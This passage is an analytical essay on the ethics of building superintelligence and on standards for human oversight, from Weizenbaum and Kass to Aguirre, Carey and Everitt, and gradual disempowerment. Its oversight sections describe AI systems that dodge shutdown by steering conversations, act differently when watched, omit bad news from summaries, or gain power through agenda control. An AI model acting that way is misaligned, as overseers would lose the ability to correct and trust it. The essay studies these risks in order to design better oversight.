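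A machine can be alien to human concerns and still do useful work for humans, so the argument needs a further premise, which seems to be that some tasks depend on who performs them. An apology that somebody else writes and sends on a person's behalf isn't really that person's apology, however well it reads. If sentencing a criminal or comforting the bereaved is like this, a machine that produces the right words has still not done the job. This is a proper reason, which even someone who feels no horror can consider, but it counts against particular uses of general AI and would not apply to a system that only proved theorems.

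Weizenbaum's wider target was what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, roughly the habit of treating every question as one about means. University of St Andrews lecture slides on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* give an example from the Vietnam War. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing didn't think it was enough to oppose it on moral grounds, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead, which turned their moral objection into a choice between weapons. Weizenbaum believed that computers strengthened this habit. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that they had amplified older pressures driving man towards "an ever more mechanistic image of himself".

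His examples have aged unevenly. He argued that speech recognition should be avoided because it might cost too much even for a large hospital, the navy might use it to control ships, and it would let machines monitor telephone calls. According to the slides from the University of St Andrews, the technology arrived anyway. The objection about cost is obsolete, but the one about surveillance isn't, because people can get used to harmful things.

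### Hofstadter's dread

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long assumed that machines with anything like a human mind were hundreds of years away. In a podcast interview posted in June 2023 and transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he said that machines might soon succeed humans and could become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He didn't know whether they would destroy humanity, but he was terrified either way. He thought about it practically every day and said "I hate it". The machines' speed and knowledge made him feel inferior, almost as if humans deserved to be eclipsed for being so forgetful and inconsistent.

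Hofstadter also said that the same change might be all right if it took hundreds of years. So his horror is partly about speed, and he might accept succession itself. His horror also comes partly from the collapse of his own theories. He had been surprised that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he now suspected that the human mind was less complex than he had believed. Some readers of the transcript replied that a language model uses each token it produces as input for the next, which gives it a kind of loop. If they are right, the success of these models is weaker evidence that minds are simple.

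### Whether horror is evidence

The best-developed dispute about horror as moral evidence concerns cloning. After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) called for a ban on cloning humans in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He argued that hardly anyone can fully justify their horror at incest or cannibalism, yet nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. Kass concluded that widespread repugnance is prima facie evidence of a violation, and that those who dismiss it as timidity or superstition bear the burden of argument.

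In *Hiding from Humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) replied that most of Kass's examples involve harm to somebody who has not consented. John Stuart Mill's principle that the law may prevent such harm already covers them, without any appeal to the wisdom of disgust. The exception is mutilating a corpse, and she thinks people should argue about that case rather than rely on disgust. She also pointed out that Jews, mixed-race couples, disabled people and the novels of James Joyce have all aroused widespread disgust. If Kass holds that the disgust was a good guide every time, she argued, his view is monstrous. If he admits that it sometimes misled people, he needs a criterion for telling good disgust from bad, which he doesn't supply.

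Nussbaum seems to have the better argument. Once somebody has a criterion, they can use it to decide the case, and the disgust adds little. Kass also gives ordinary reasons against cloning, which readers can judge separately. But a weaker version of his position survives, because people sometimes sense that a thing is wrong before they can say why. Strong and widespread horror is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, and perhaps to wait while looking if the step would be hard to reverse. If the search finds nothing, the horror can't establish that the step is wrong.

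Even the weaker claim has less support when applied to AI. Kass could cite opinion polls showing overwhelming opposition to human cloning, and he insisted that people were not reacting merely to its novelty. Reactions to artificial minds are more mixed, and they are obviously due in part to novelty.

Nussbaum's criticism also has limits, because it applies to disgust and not to emotions in general. She thinks emotions contain beliefs, which may be true or false, and she distrusts disgust because its central belief is about contamination. She cites experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people sniffed the same odour of decay from two vials. Those who thought it came from cheese usually liked it, and those who thought it came from faeces were repelled. Disgust, unlike fear of danger, can persist after the danger is gone. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once somebody has removed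 the poison, but they refuse a sterilised cockroach. Hofstadter's terror has little to do with contamination, so the ugly history of disgust doesn't discredit it, and judging it requires examining what he is afraid of.

### Loss of human standing

Hofstadter feels that humans might deserve to be eclipsed, which makes sense only if a being's worth depends on its abilities. People don't judge one another's worth this way. A forgetful old woman doesn't lose her claim to her house because a cleverer neighbour would make better use of it. Feeling inferior may be painful, but it isn't a reason against building the machine.

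Someone who no longer has any say in how their society develops has lost something real, even if they are healthy and rich. Pachocki wants to preserve human agency and give being human an intrinsic value in a world where AI could do most tasks. Weizenbaum's worry about a mechanistic self-image could also be a reason for concern if living with thinking machines led people to treat each other as machines, but that is a prediction about behaviour and needs evidence. Learning that the mind is simpler than Hofstadter hoped would not in itself harm anyone.

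### Replacement by successors

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that the AIs that would replace humans are "literally our descendants". He thinks evolution gave humans a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, and that this fear is misplaced with AI. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a person and that person's descendants, and says most of this has been culture for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are now passing on such genes by giving AI systems tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which those systems will pass on to the AIs they help to build. He adds that natural selection favours parents who favour their descendants, even very different ones.

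Hanson compares AI with settling space. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep everyone on Earth for fear that people in space would eventually outnumber and perhaps kill those who stayed. His reasons are that no space people exist yet and that they would be everyone's descendants.

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) criticises Hanson's passage about descendants on the ground that what natural selection favours doesn't settle what people ought to want, even if one accepts his broad use of "genes". Nussbaum makes the same point against Kass, arguing that his disgust would not gain moral authority from being part of our evolutionary heritage. Hanson also assumes that the human tendencies will take hold in AIs and survive, which people worried about alignment doubt. A machine that had learned to talk about friendship without valuing it would be a poor descendant.

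Kass would probably reject the word "descendants" as well. He thinks that having a child means accepting that you will be replaced by someone who arrives as a surprise and a gift, whereas a clone is somebody's project. AI systems are projects too, although developers don't design them in detail.

Hanson weakens the idea that succession is horrible in itself by pointing out that every generation gives way to another, and that future humans may also come to hold values that would appal people now. But most parents who accept that their children will outlive them would object to being pushed aside next year. In 2023 Hanson thought AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans in most job tasks. In 2026 Pachocki expected systems to drive an increasing share of their own development within the next few years. If the successors arrive that soon, they will live alongside the people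 they replace, and the fear of rivals that Hanson dismisses becomes relevant again.

### Risk without consent

A company that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever risk it carries, including people who will gain nothing from it and people in countries with no influence over the company. Nobody has asked for their consent, and they arguably have a complaint even if all goes well, as pedestrians do against a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

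One objection to requiring everybody's consent is that drivers, airlines and chemical plants all impose risks on strangers, so such a rule would forbid most of modern life. People tolerate these risks roughly because they are small, those exposed to them also benefit, courts can compensate victims and legislatures set limits. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and governments have so far set few limits that address it.

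The strength of the complaint depends on the size of the risk. If the chance that a superintelligence kills everybody is one in a million, each person bears a lower risk than many they accept from traffic, so an individual complaint looks weak. Across eight billion people, that risk still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, plus a small chance that humanity has no future. If the chance is one in a hundred, every individual has a strong complaint, even without appealing to humanity as a whole.

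This objection is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on sharing anybody's dread. It fits Mill's concern with harm to people who have not consented, and it supports what Nussbaum calls indignation, a response to wrongful harm that rests on reasons people can share. However, it doesn't show that building the machine is wrong in itself, because it applies only if building the machine carries some risk, and public decisions could partly answer it. A legislature can't get everyone's consent, but it can give people a say, and a treaty could extend that to other countries.

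Kass calls cloning a person an unethical experiment on the resulting child and says nobody can presume that child's consent. No child agrees to be born, so lack of consent can't be the whole objection. He also cites the danger of deformity and argues that parents can wrong a child by conceiving it, for example if they pass on the AIDS virus. A developer who had good reason to expect that a new AI system would suffer might wrong it in a similar way by building it.

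### Making a mind we cannot understand

People already make minds they don't fully understand whenever they have children. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the columnist Dagomar Degroot (2026) describes a network of about 90 billion processors that fire in response to electrochemical inputs, and invites readers to doubt that it can think before revealing that it is the human brain. Not understanding a mind therefore doesn't by itself make it wrong to create one. But children resemble their parents and start out weak, and families have long experience of raising them. Someone who makes a powerful mind without those advantages can't vouch for what it will do. That is a reason for restraint while the ignorance lasts, though it may not be permanent, and the reason is stronger the more powerful the system would be.

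The same ignorance means the makers don't know whether they are mistreating the AI. Carlsmith wishes people would approach artificial minds more gently. He admires Craig Foster, a filmmaker who dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reached out and touched his hand. When Carlsmith first used the language model GPT-3, he wanted to ask it, softly, what it was. He distrusts claims that such a system is "just statistics", because he thinks the word "just" often expresses boredom more than knowledge.

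Foster had little to fear from an octopus, unlike Treadwell among his grizzly bears. Carlsmith concludes from this contrast that care for another creature has to go together with caution about it. He notes that enemy soldiers have fears and anxious mothers, but that this was no reason to meet the Nazis with non-violence. He also recommends the film *Arrival*, in which scientists greet far more powerful aliens with a whiteboard from behind a transparent barrier.

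Degroot wants adaptation to be mutual, with humanity also aligning itself with the needs of intelligent machines. He sees echoes of colonialism in how people exploit increasingly capable systems, and he hopes for a kind of alignment that helps machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them. He believes this could give humans a bright future beside more capable minds. The colonial comparison is strongest if the machines have interests of their own, since otherwise people would give something up for no one's benefit. Mutual adaptation also requires finding out what a machine needs, which is difficult when, as Carlsmith warns, it may have incentives to appear more sentient than it is.

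### Reasonable fear and prejudice

Hanson suspects that much of the fear is prejudice. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes it partly to people who recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and partly to a fear of change that is stronger where people know less. A reader of his blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* replied that he and his friends generally welcome new technology, but fear superhuman AI because humans wiped out many less intelligent species. That comparison may be a poor one, but people who don't feel the fear can examine it because it specifies a harm and a cause. Nussbaum makes a similar distinction in an interview, Reason's *Discussing Disgust*. She says a parent whose child has been murdered can give others reasons to share the anger, but somebody disgusted by gay men has no reasons that could persuade others to share the disgust.

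Fear of something unfamiliar is reasonable when it responds to what the thing might do and would shrink if that possibility went away. It is prejudice when it attaches to the kind of thing, regardless of what the thing does. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same feature in something familiar. Somebody who fears a secretive machine in charge of the courts should also fear a secretive ministry in that role. If only the machine frightens them, secrecy is not their real objection. Rozin's mushrooms suggest another test, which is to imagine the danger removed and see whether the aversion goes too. Some aversion can reasonably remain, as Weizenbaum's objection to a machine judge would even if the judge were harmless, but anyone who still objects should be able to say what else is at stake.

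Lack of knowledge doesn't by itself make a fear irrational. A person who finds an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory is right not to drink from it, but would be wrong to insist it was poison after a chemist's test showed otherwise. Prejudice against people also injures somebody who already exists, whereas declining to build an AI can't wrong it, because there is no AI to be made worse off. Hanson's remark that there can be no rivalry with space people before there are any applies here too. Once an AI has been built, that defence no longer applies. If the AI has interests, people who refuse to look at the evidence about it may be treating it unjustly, even if they were right to oppose building it.

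## What would count as adequate oversight or adaptation

Evidence about whether people can supervise an AI system means little without a standard for adequate supervision. Most existing technology would fail a standard that required users to understand a system or regulators to check its every decision. Few passengers could explain an aircraft's flight computer, and no regulator checks every decision a bank makes. Requiring only that a person be present would be too lax, because any machine could meet that requirement.

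The right standard of oversight depends on what could go wrong. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) accept that a text game run by an AI arguably needs no oversight. A pump that delivers drugs to a patient clearly does need it.

### Aguirre's five properties

Anthony Aguirre, who thinks general AI is dangerous by default, proposes a demanding test in *Control Inversion* (2025). He defines "meaningful human control" by five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown.

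Aguirre argues that people could essentially never have this much control over a superintelligence. They would be trying to control an opponent faster and more strategic than they are, while competition between companies kept weakening the safeguards. He thinks even perfect alignment wouldn't help, because the machine would think too fast and too deeply for human control to mean much. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 435* that he found this point persuasive when Aguirre compared humanity to a chief executive living at a fiftieth of his company's speed.

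Aguirre is less absolute in *Control Inversion* than in his earlier essay. He allows that engineers might in theory build a controllable superintelligence, but they would have to use formally verified systems, whose properties are proved mathematically, and expand its abilities gradually. This concession matters because if no possible machine could meet the standard for control, the answer would be no whatever the evidence showed.

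Comprehensibility seems the easiest of the five to do without. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full account of how the drugs cause unconsciousness. They know what dose to give, which signs mean trouble and how to respond. A lecturer at Gresham College (2026) took the stricter view that "if we cannot read a system, we cannot control or govern it." But the same lecture describes people managing general-purpose language models by filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring behaviour and keeping humans involved in decisions, all of which can be done without reading a model's inner workings.

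Unlike an anaesthetic, an AI system might behave differently when it is being watched. If a system's record is a poor guide to what it will do next, people need to understand more of it before they can rely on it. The online essay *What Success Might Look Like* imagines a human in charge of a vastly more intelligent entity, but it first assumes that people have solved various technical and political problems. If people could already trust the entity to comply, understanding it would matter less.

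People can sometimes do without the ability to change a system's goals too, if they can replace the system instead. A client who can't change a builder's ambitions can still hire another builder. Whether people need to override individual decisions depends mostly on speed. A car's fuel-injection system works too fast for anyone to intervene, so engineers set its limits in advance. A court, by contrast, has both the time and good reason to reconsider a prison sentence.

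All of these powers depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. If a system makes *r* decisions an hour, a fraction *p* of them cause damage costing *h* each, and people take *T* hours to notice and stop it, the expected loss is about *r* × *p* × *h* × *T*. Suppose it makes a thousand decisions an hour and one in ten thousand causes £500 of damage. With the same off switch, the loss is about £100 if people notice and stop it within two hours, and £36,000 if they take thirty days. If a single mistake could kill thousands of people, stopping the system afterwards is too late, and only limits set beforehand are adequate. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles, which makes sense because a system can have any one without the others.

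### Before, during and after

Manheim and Homewood divide supervision according to when it happens and who does it. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for review after the event and the work of managers or regulators at any time. The definitions given earlier instead separate judging a system from having power over it. Under both sets of definitions, an alarm that detects strange behaviour can help prevent failures only if somebody can then intervene.

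Control, as Manheim and Homewood define it, requires either clear limits set in advance or a person who can make a sound judgement in time. Setting limits in advance works well when engineers know the operating conditions, as with an autopilot that crews may use only at certain altitudes and speeds. It is much harder for a system that people can use for anything. Adding a person doesn't solve this if their job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which Manheim and Homewood call a veneer of oversight.

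Review after the event works if people can detect the failure and undo it without too much effort or expense. It can work for fraudulent payments, many of which a bank can reverse, but not for failures that kill someone. Some failures are also hard to detect. If a program sends more police to a district, they will probably record more crime there, which makes the program's prediction look correct.

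Changing how a system is used can make its oversight inadequate, even if the software stays the same. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. That plan fails if someone uses the car to transport children.

They therefore want developers to argue, for each risk, that their supervision is sufficient. The developer should say which failure the method addresses, what the human does, what conditions the method needs, how it could fail and when somebody will review it. They add that in some cases no known method is sufficient. This risk-by-risk standard is the most practical of the standards for control because an auditor can check the answers one risk at a time. An auditor can't use it to reach a single verdict on whether a whole system is under control, though such a verdict may not be possible.

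### Who is responsible

Philosophers also use the phrase "meaningful human control", in a different sense from Aguirre's. The idea came from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that a machine could kill somebody and leave no one properly responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on two conditions that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed:

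- Tracking: the system, including its human operators, responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do, what effects it might have and what is morally at stake.

They compare tracking to the way a thermometer's mercury responds to temperature but not to humidity. A hiring program should likewise respond to whether a candidate can do the job, not to an irrelevant facial expression.

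Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so a well-designed system could satisfy both while working alone. One knowledgeable person is enough to satisfy tracing, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They describe a car whose maker advertises its autonomy but expects the driver to stay alert at all times. If it crashes, the driver may be blamed for failing at a task that the design made very difficult.

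Tracking also does not settle whose reasons count when, for instance, an employer wants speed and an applicant wants a fair hearing. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, found that attempts to apply meaningful human control had diverged, and proposed common principles to bring them together. A superintelligence that did nothing wrong might still fail the tracing condition because no human understood its possible effects, so the standard is better suited to assigning responsibility than to predicting harm.

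### A shutdown button that works

An off switch is of little use if the machine can talk people out of pressing it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) imagine a very competent chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when the user does. Carey and Everitt define a safe relationship between a system and its overseer by three conditions. Let H = 0 mean that the person requests shutdown, let S = 0 mean that the system and any agents it has created shut down, and let U measure how good the outcome is for the person, with zero as an acceptable baseline.

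- Obedience: a request always leads to shutdown, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that this holds whatever caused the request.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given the information they have, continuing is worse in expectation than stopping. The system must act in a way that ensures this.
- Caution: stopping the system is acceptable on average, so E[U if stopped] ≥ 0.

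A system that meets all three conditions can't make the person worse off than the baseline on average. Whenever stopping would be better, the person asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, the expected outcome is at least as good as stopping. The average is therefore at least E[U if stopped], which the caution condition requires to be zero or higher.

Vigilance prevents the system from avoiding shutdown through lies, threats or silence. Caution prevents it from making itself indispensable, since a sensible person wouldn't switch off a system they couldn't live without. Other manipulation remains possible, as in Carey and Everitt's example of a system that cures cancer and also manipulates somebody into giving it more computing power. The person would still be better off letting it run, so the three conditions allow the manipulation, and ruling it out would require a further rule.

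Russell's proposal, in which a machine stays uncertain about what people want, doesn't guarantee obedience. Carey and Everitt cite earlier work in which such a machine ignores instructions because the person giving them isn't fully rational, or because the machine started with mistaken beliefs about human values. A machine could also judge correctly when to stop while ignoring instructions. That would often serve people's interests, but someone who simply wanted it to obey would have no control.

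Carey and Everitt's standard is hard to apply because vigilance and caution depend on what people truly value. They admit that an engineer who could write those values down in full would have much less need for a shutdown button. They suggest imperfect substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training systems to prefer small and reversible effects. It is still unclear how close a substitute must come to the formal conditions to be safe in practice.

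### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a lower standard for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

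Article 14 requires a more modest kind of comprehension than Aguirre does, and doesn't mention changing a system's goals. Unlike his list, it includes automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Its safe stop resembles Carey and Everitt's "caution". It has no full equivalent of their "vigilance", though another article bans some harmful manipulation. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act assumes, without evidence, that human oversight is effective, and leaves standards bodies to work out what oversight requires.

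Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

### Adapting to what AI can do

Society can also prepare for AI systems that it doesn't control. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability, holding fixed how widely it has spread. They sort measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage.

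Suppose a criminal uses AI to imitate a man's voice and asks his mother for money. The threat of prosecution makes the call less likely. A family password makes it less likely to work, and a refund from the bank limits the damage if it does. As a rough formula,

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × damage.

Halving each of the three factors cuts the expected harm to an eighth. No single measure has to be perfect, and the mother doesn't need to know how the voice model works.

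This formula could miss a loss of influence that costs nobody any money. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes such losses by defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People must be able to revise their goals, and they need a working process for noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of their organisations must work towards compatible goals.

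By this definition, a town that wants a reliable food supply can remain in control without directing the AI systems that plan deliveries, as long as it gets the food and can change its mind about what it wants. It can also lose control if those systems break down, even though no machine has taken over. Chin and colleagues point out that control depends on which party is considered and at what level, so the delivery company may be in control while the town isn't.

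### Time to prepare

Passwords, laws and spare equipment take time to put in place. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. How long the buffer lasts depends largely on how fast costs fall. If a capability first costs *C*, a small group can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the group can afford it after log(*C*/*B*)/log(*f*) years. A group with $1 million could afford a $100 million capability after two years if costs fall tenfold each year, and after more than six and a half years if they halve each year. Hospitals that need four years to replace vulnerable equipment would be ready in time only in the slower case.

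Calls to pace AI development, including Pachocki's, rely partly on this need for time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate. Signatories of the earlier and stricter Superintelligence Statement want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement had more than 120,000 signatures by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025).

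A slowdown might give alignment researchers time to solve their problem even if the rest of society needed no extra time to adapt. The argument about adaptation needs two further premises, that preparation takes time that better AI can't save and that people will use the extra time to prepare. Pachocki's point about defence weakens the first premise, because defenders may need advanced AI themselves.

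Who slows down also matters. Suppose the leading company would develop a dangerous capability in January and its rivals a year later. If only the leader waits six months, the world has six months' warning before its rivals catch up, instead of twelve. If they all wait, the warning is still twelve months, and everybody has six more months to prepare before the capability exists, though they can't test it yet. Slowing down therefore helps adaptation most when companies coordinate, and when those that reach a capability first give defenders early access.

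### Losing influence while every system obeys

Extra time could make matters worse if people spend it handing more decisions to machines. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In a summary that *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes, they argue that even incremental progress in AI, without any coordinated attempt to seize power, poses a substantial risk that humans will eventually lose theirs. The argument runs roughly like this:

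1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost all of these roles.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. Therefore, people can lose influence over their institutions even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

People may not have to be economically useful to have influence. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote, and governments pay close attention to them. Voting might lose its force, though, in a state that could raise revenue and run its police without most citizens' cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues also think losses of influence in one area can spread to others, as when economic power shapes politics and culture.

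In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes "agenda control", in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options that humans see. People wouldn't know what it had left out, and no single decision need look like a mistake. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A falling override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because the AI may be giving better advice. To check whether staff still catch bad advice, an organisation could plant some bad recommendations and count how many they reject.

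### Rost's six tests

Losing influence is a political problem as well as a technical one, and political theory has its own standards for powerful institutions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies six of these standards to a hypothetical superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Humans could legally suspend or dissolve that role and would have to renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job. He treats all six standards as necessary, although he accepts that no existing institution meets them all perfectly.

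| Test | Question | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A risk-scoring program in criminal courts | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others demand explanations and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
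| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels can't? | National parliaments' objections to EU proposals | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |

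On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes secret reasoning from reasoning that no human could follow. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult the risk-scoring program COMPAS even though its developer kept its workings secret. Disclosure could have solved the secrecy, but it wouldn't help citizens judge decisions that depended on reasoning no human could understand.

The machine fails non-domination, like a master who never gives his slave an order but could. It fails subsidiarity because legislators who see it perform well will keep giving it new tasks. Each transfer may be democratic, but together they leave lower levels of government with little to do. A single machine would also be a single point of failure, which several machines checking each other might avoid.

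Rost's most useful observation is that checks can fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but its officials still have to answer to legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. With a superintelligence, all these checks would depend on outsiders being able to judge its work independently. If outsiders lost that ability, no check would make up for another's failure.

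He considers the objection that his tests have the answer built in, since they come from democratic theories made for humans. He replies that the tests don't reject everything, because existing institutions get varied results. This only partly answers the objection. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the checks that work for human institutions, so those checks fail under a radical gap almost by definition. It would take measurement and experiment to find out whether any real AI system creates such a gap.

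### A thousand software agents

Suppose a firm that handles card payments for small shops has a thousand AI agents writing and installing its software. Each agent makes 20 changes a day, for a total of 20,000. The firm's 50 engineers can each properly review 20 changes a day, or 5 per cent of the total, and automated tests check everything. The agents can't move money, and one command is supposed to stop them all. They have worked well for two years.

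The firm meets part of Aguirre's standard. It has limits on what the agents can do, a shutdown command and a way to reverse changes. It can also rewrite the agents' instructions, though this may not alter goals they acquired in training. It doesn't meet the requirement for comprehensibility, because nobody understands the software as a whole any more.

Under Manheim and Homewood's approach, adequate oversight depends on the risk. If the software charges a shop too much, the firm can find the error later and refund it, so review after the event may be enough. If it leaks card numbers, nobody can take them back, so the firm must keep the agents away from that data. They don't regard real-time human review of AI-written code as meaningful in complex systems, since even the developers often don't understand what a change will do. If one change in two thousand is harmful, the agents make ten harmful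 changes a day, and even a perfect review of a random 5 per cent catches only one every two days.

One senior engineer who understands the agents and knows what a missed payment means to a shop could satisfy the tracing condition. But if her manager holds her responsible for all 20,000 changes, she answers for far more changes than she can control.

The firm's oversight is weakest when measured against Carey and Everitt's conditions. Even if each agent independently obeyed the stop command 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all thousand stopped would be only about 37 per cent. The engineers decide whether to use the command by reading summaries that the agents write, and a summary that leaves out bad news makes them less vigilant. After two years, the firm may also be unable to maintain its software without the agents, so a long shutdown could leave shops unable to take cards. Article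 14 probably doesn't apply here, because the Act doesn't list writing payment software as a high-risk use.

A shopkeeper who accepts cash and has a second card reader may be well adapted to the firm's failures, even if the firm oversees its AI agents very poorly. Her protection depends on the second reader's supplier using a different AI model, because identical agents could fail in the same way on the same day. The firm's managers choose between plans the agents draw up, and rarely reject them. No agent has disobeyed, but Kulveit and colleagues would have reason to worry, especially if most other firms worked this way. The firm could make the stop command usable again by paying some engineers to keep a simpler payment system running, even if they understood the agents no better.

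### Two checklists

For oversight of a particular risk:

- Have the overseers shown, perhaps with planted errors, that they can recognise the failure?
- Would they notice it in time to prevent or undo the harm? If not, do fixed limits guard against it?
- Do the limits and the stop command work without the system's cooperation?
- Does a shutdown also stop any agents the system has started, and can people manage without it during repairs?
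- Do the overseers have information that the system didn't write or select?
- Does the person responsible have the time, knowledge and authority to say no?

For adaptation to a particular capability:

- Do people have ways to discourage harmful uses, block attempts and repair damage?
- Will those measures be ready before the capability becomes cheap and common?
- If an AI system fails, is there a substitute that doesn't share its flaws?
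- Can the people it affects contest a decision and get it changed?
- Can people still take back a task they have given to a machine, and do they ever do it?
- Do people who don't own or build AI systems still have a say in how those systems are used?

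## Philosophical arguments about the limits of human understanding and attention

A person usually has to understand something of what an AI system was doing to recognise that it made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether there are things humans could never understand. If there are, a superintelligence might act for reasons that people could not grasp however long they studied them. Even if there aren't, people could run out of time before they understood its reasons.

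### Minds with built-in limits

McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, calls a question a "problem" for creatures that could in principle answer it. It is a "mystery" for creatures whose minds can't reach the answer, even though there is nothing supernatural about the subject. The same question can be a problem for one species and a mystery for another. Philosophers call the second situation cognitive closure. McGinn's reasons for thinking that it may affect humans are roughly these:

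1. Human minds are products of nature, and evolved creatures generally have areas of intellectual weakness.
2. Nothing requires the world to be intelligible to the creatures that happen to live in it.
3. Therefore, there may be perfectly ordinary facts that humans will never be able to understand.

McGinn imagines intelligent beings who can think of gaps between objects but can't form the idea of gaps inside them. They would wonder how anyone can squeeze a sponge or cut a loaf in two. Anyone who knows about atoms could tell them the answer, but these "continuous-thinkers" could not understand it, and the question would seem profoundly philosophical to them. McGinn suspects that consciousness and free will puzzle humans for the same sort of reason.

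All this makes closure possible, and McGinn asks only that readers respect the hypothesis, even if they don't believe it. A real human case would be hard to identify, because a question people can never answer looks much like one they haven't answered yet. McGinn also distinguishes closure from bias, in which a mind is badly suited to a question but may still answer it indirectly. The continuous-thinkers might find an equation for how far a gas shrinks under pressure, and use it to build good pumps, without ever picturing the gaps. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, suggests that quantum physics may be near the limit of human comprehension, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century. But engineers use it to design lasers, so it seems a better example of bias than closure.

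Thomas Nagel used a simpler case in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, examines in detail:

1. People who never developed past the mental age of nine could not understand some truths that other adults understand.
2. Those truths would hold all the same.
3. There could be beings as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people.
4. Therefore, there could be truths that ordinary adults can never understand.

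The third step is the doubtful one. Growing up may take a mind past a threshold beyond which it can eventually understand anything, in which case there is no second gap of the same kind. Edward instead objects that Nagel explains why the conclusion seems natural but doesn't answer his opponents' reasons for rejecting it.

Edward's own example is a child who knows the rules of chess, watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that this child will only ever understand simple positions. The child has every concept the explanation uses, such as "king" and "move", but can't keep the whole explanation in mind at once. People could be just as unable to follow a superintelligence's explanation, even if it used only familiar words.

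### Translation and universal explanation

The best-known argument against radically alien concepts comes from Donald Davidson's essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). In simplified form:

1. Beings with their own scheme of concepts could use it to say things, many of them true.
2. If the scheme were wholly alien, they would have a language that was largely true but that nobody could translate into ours.
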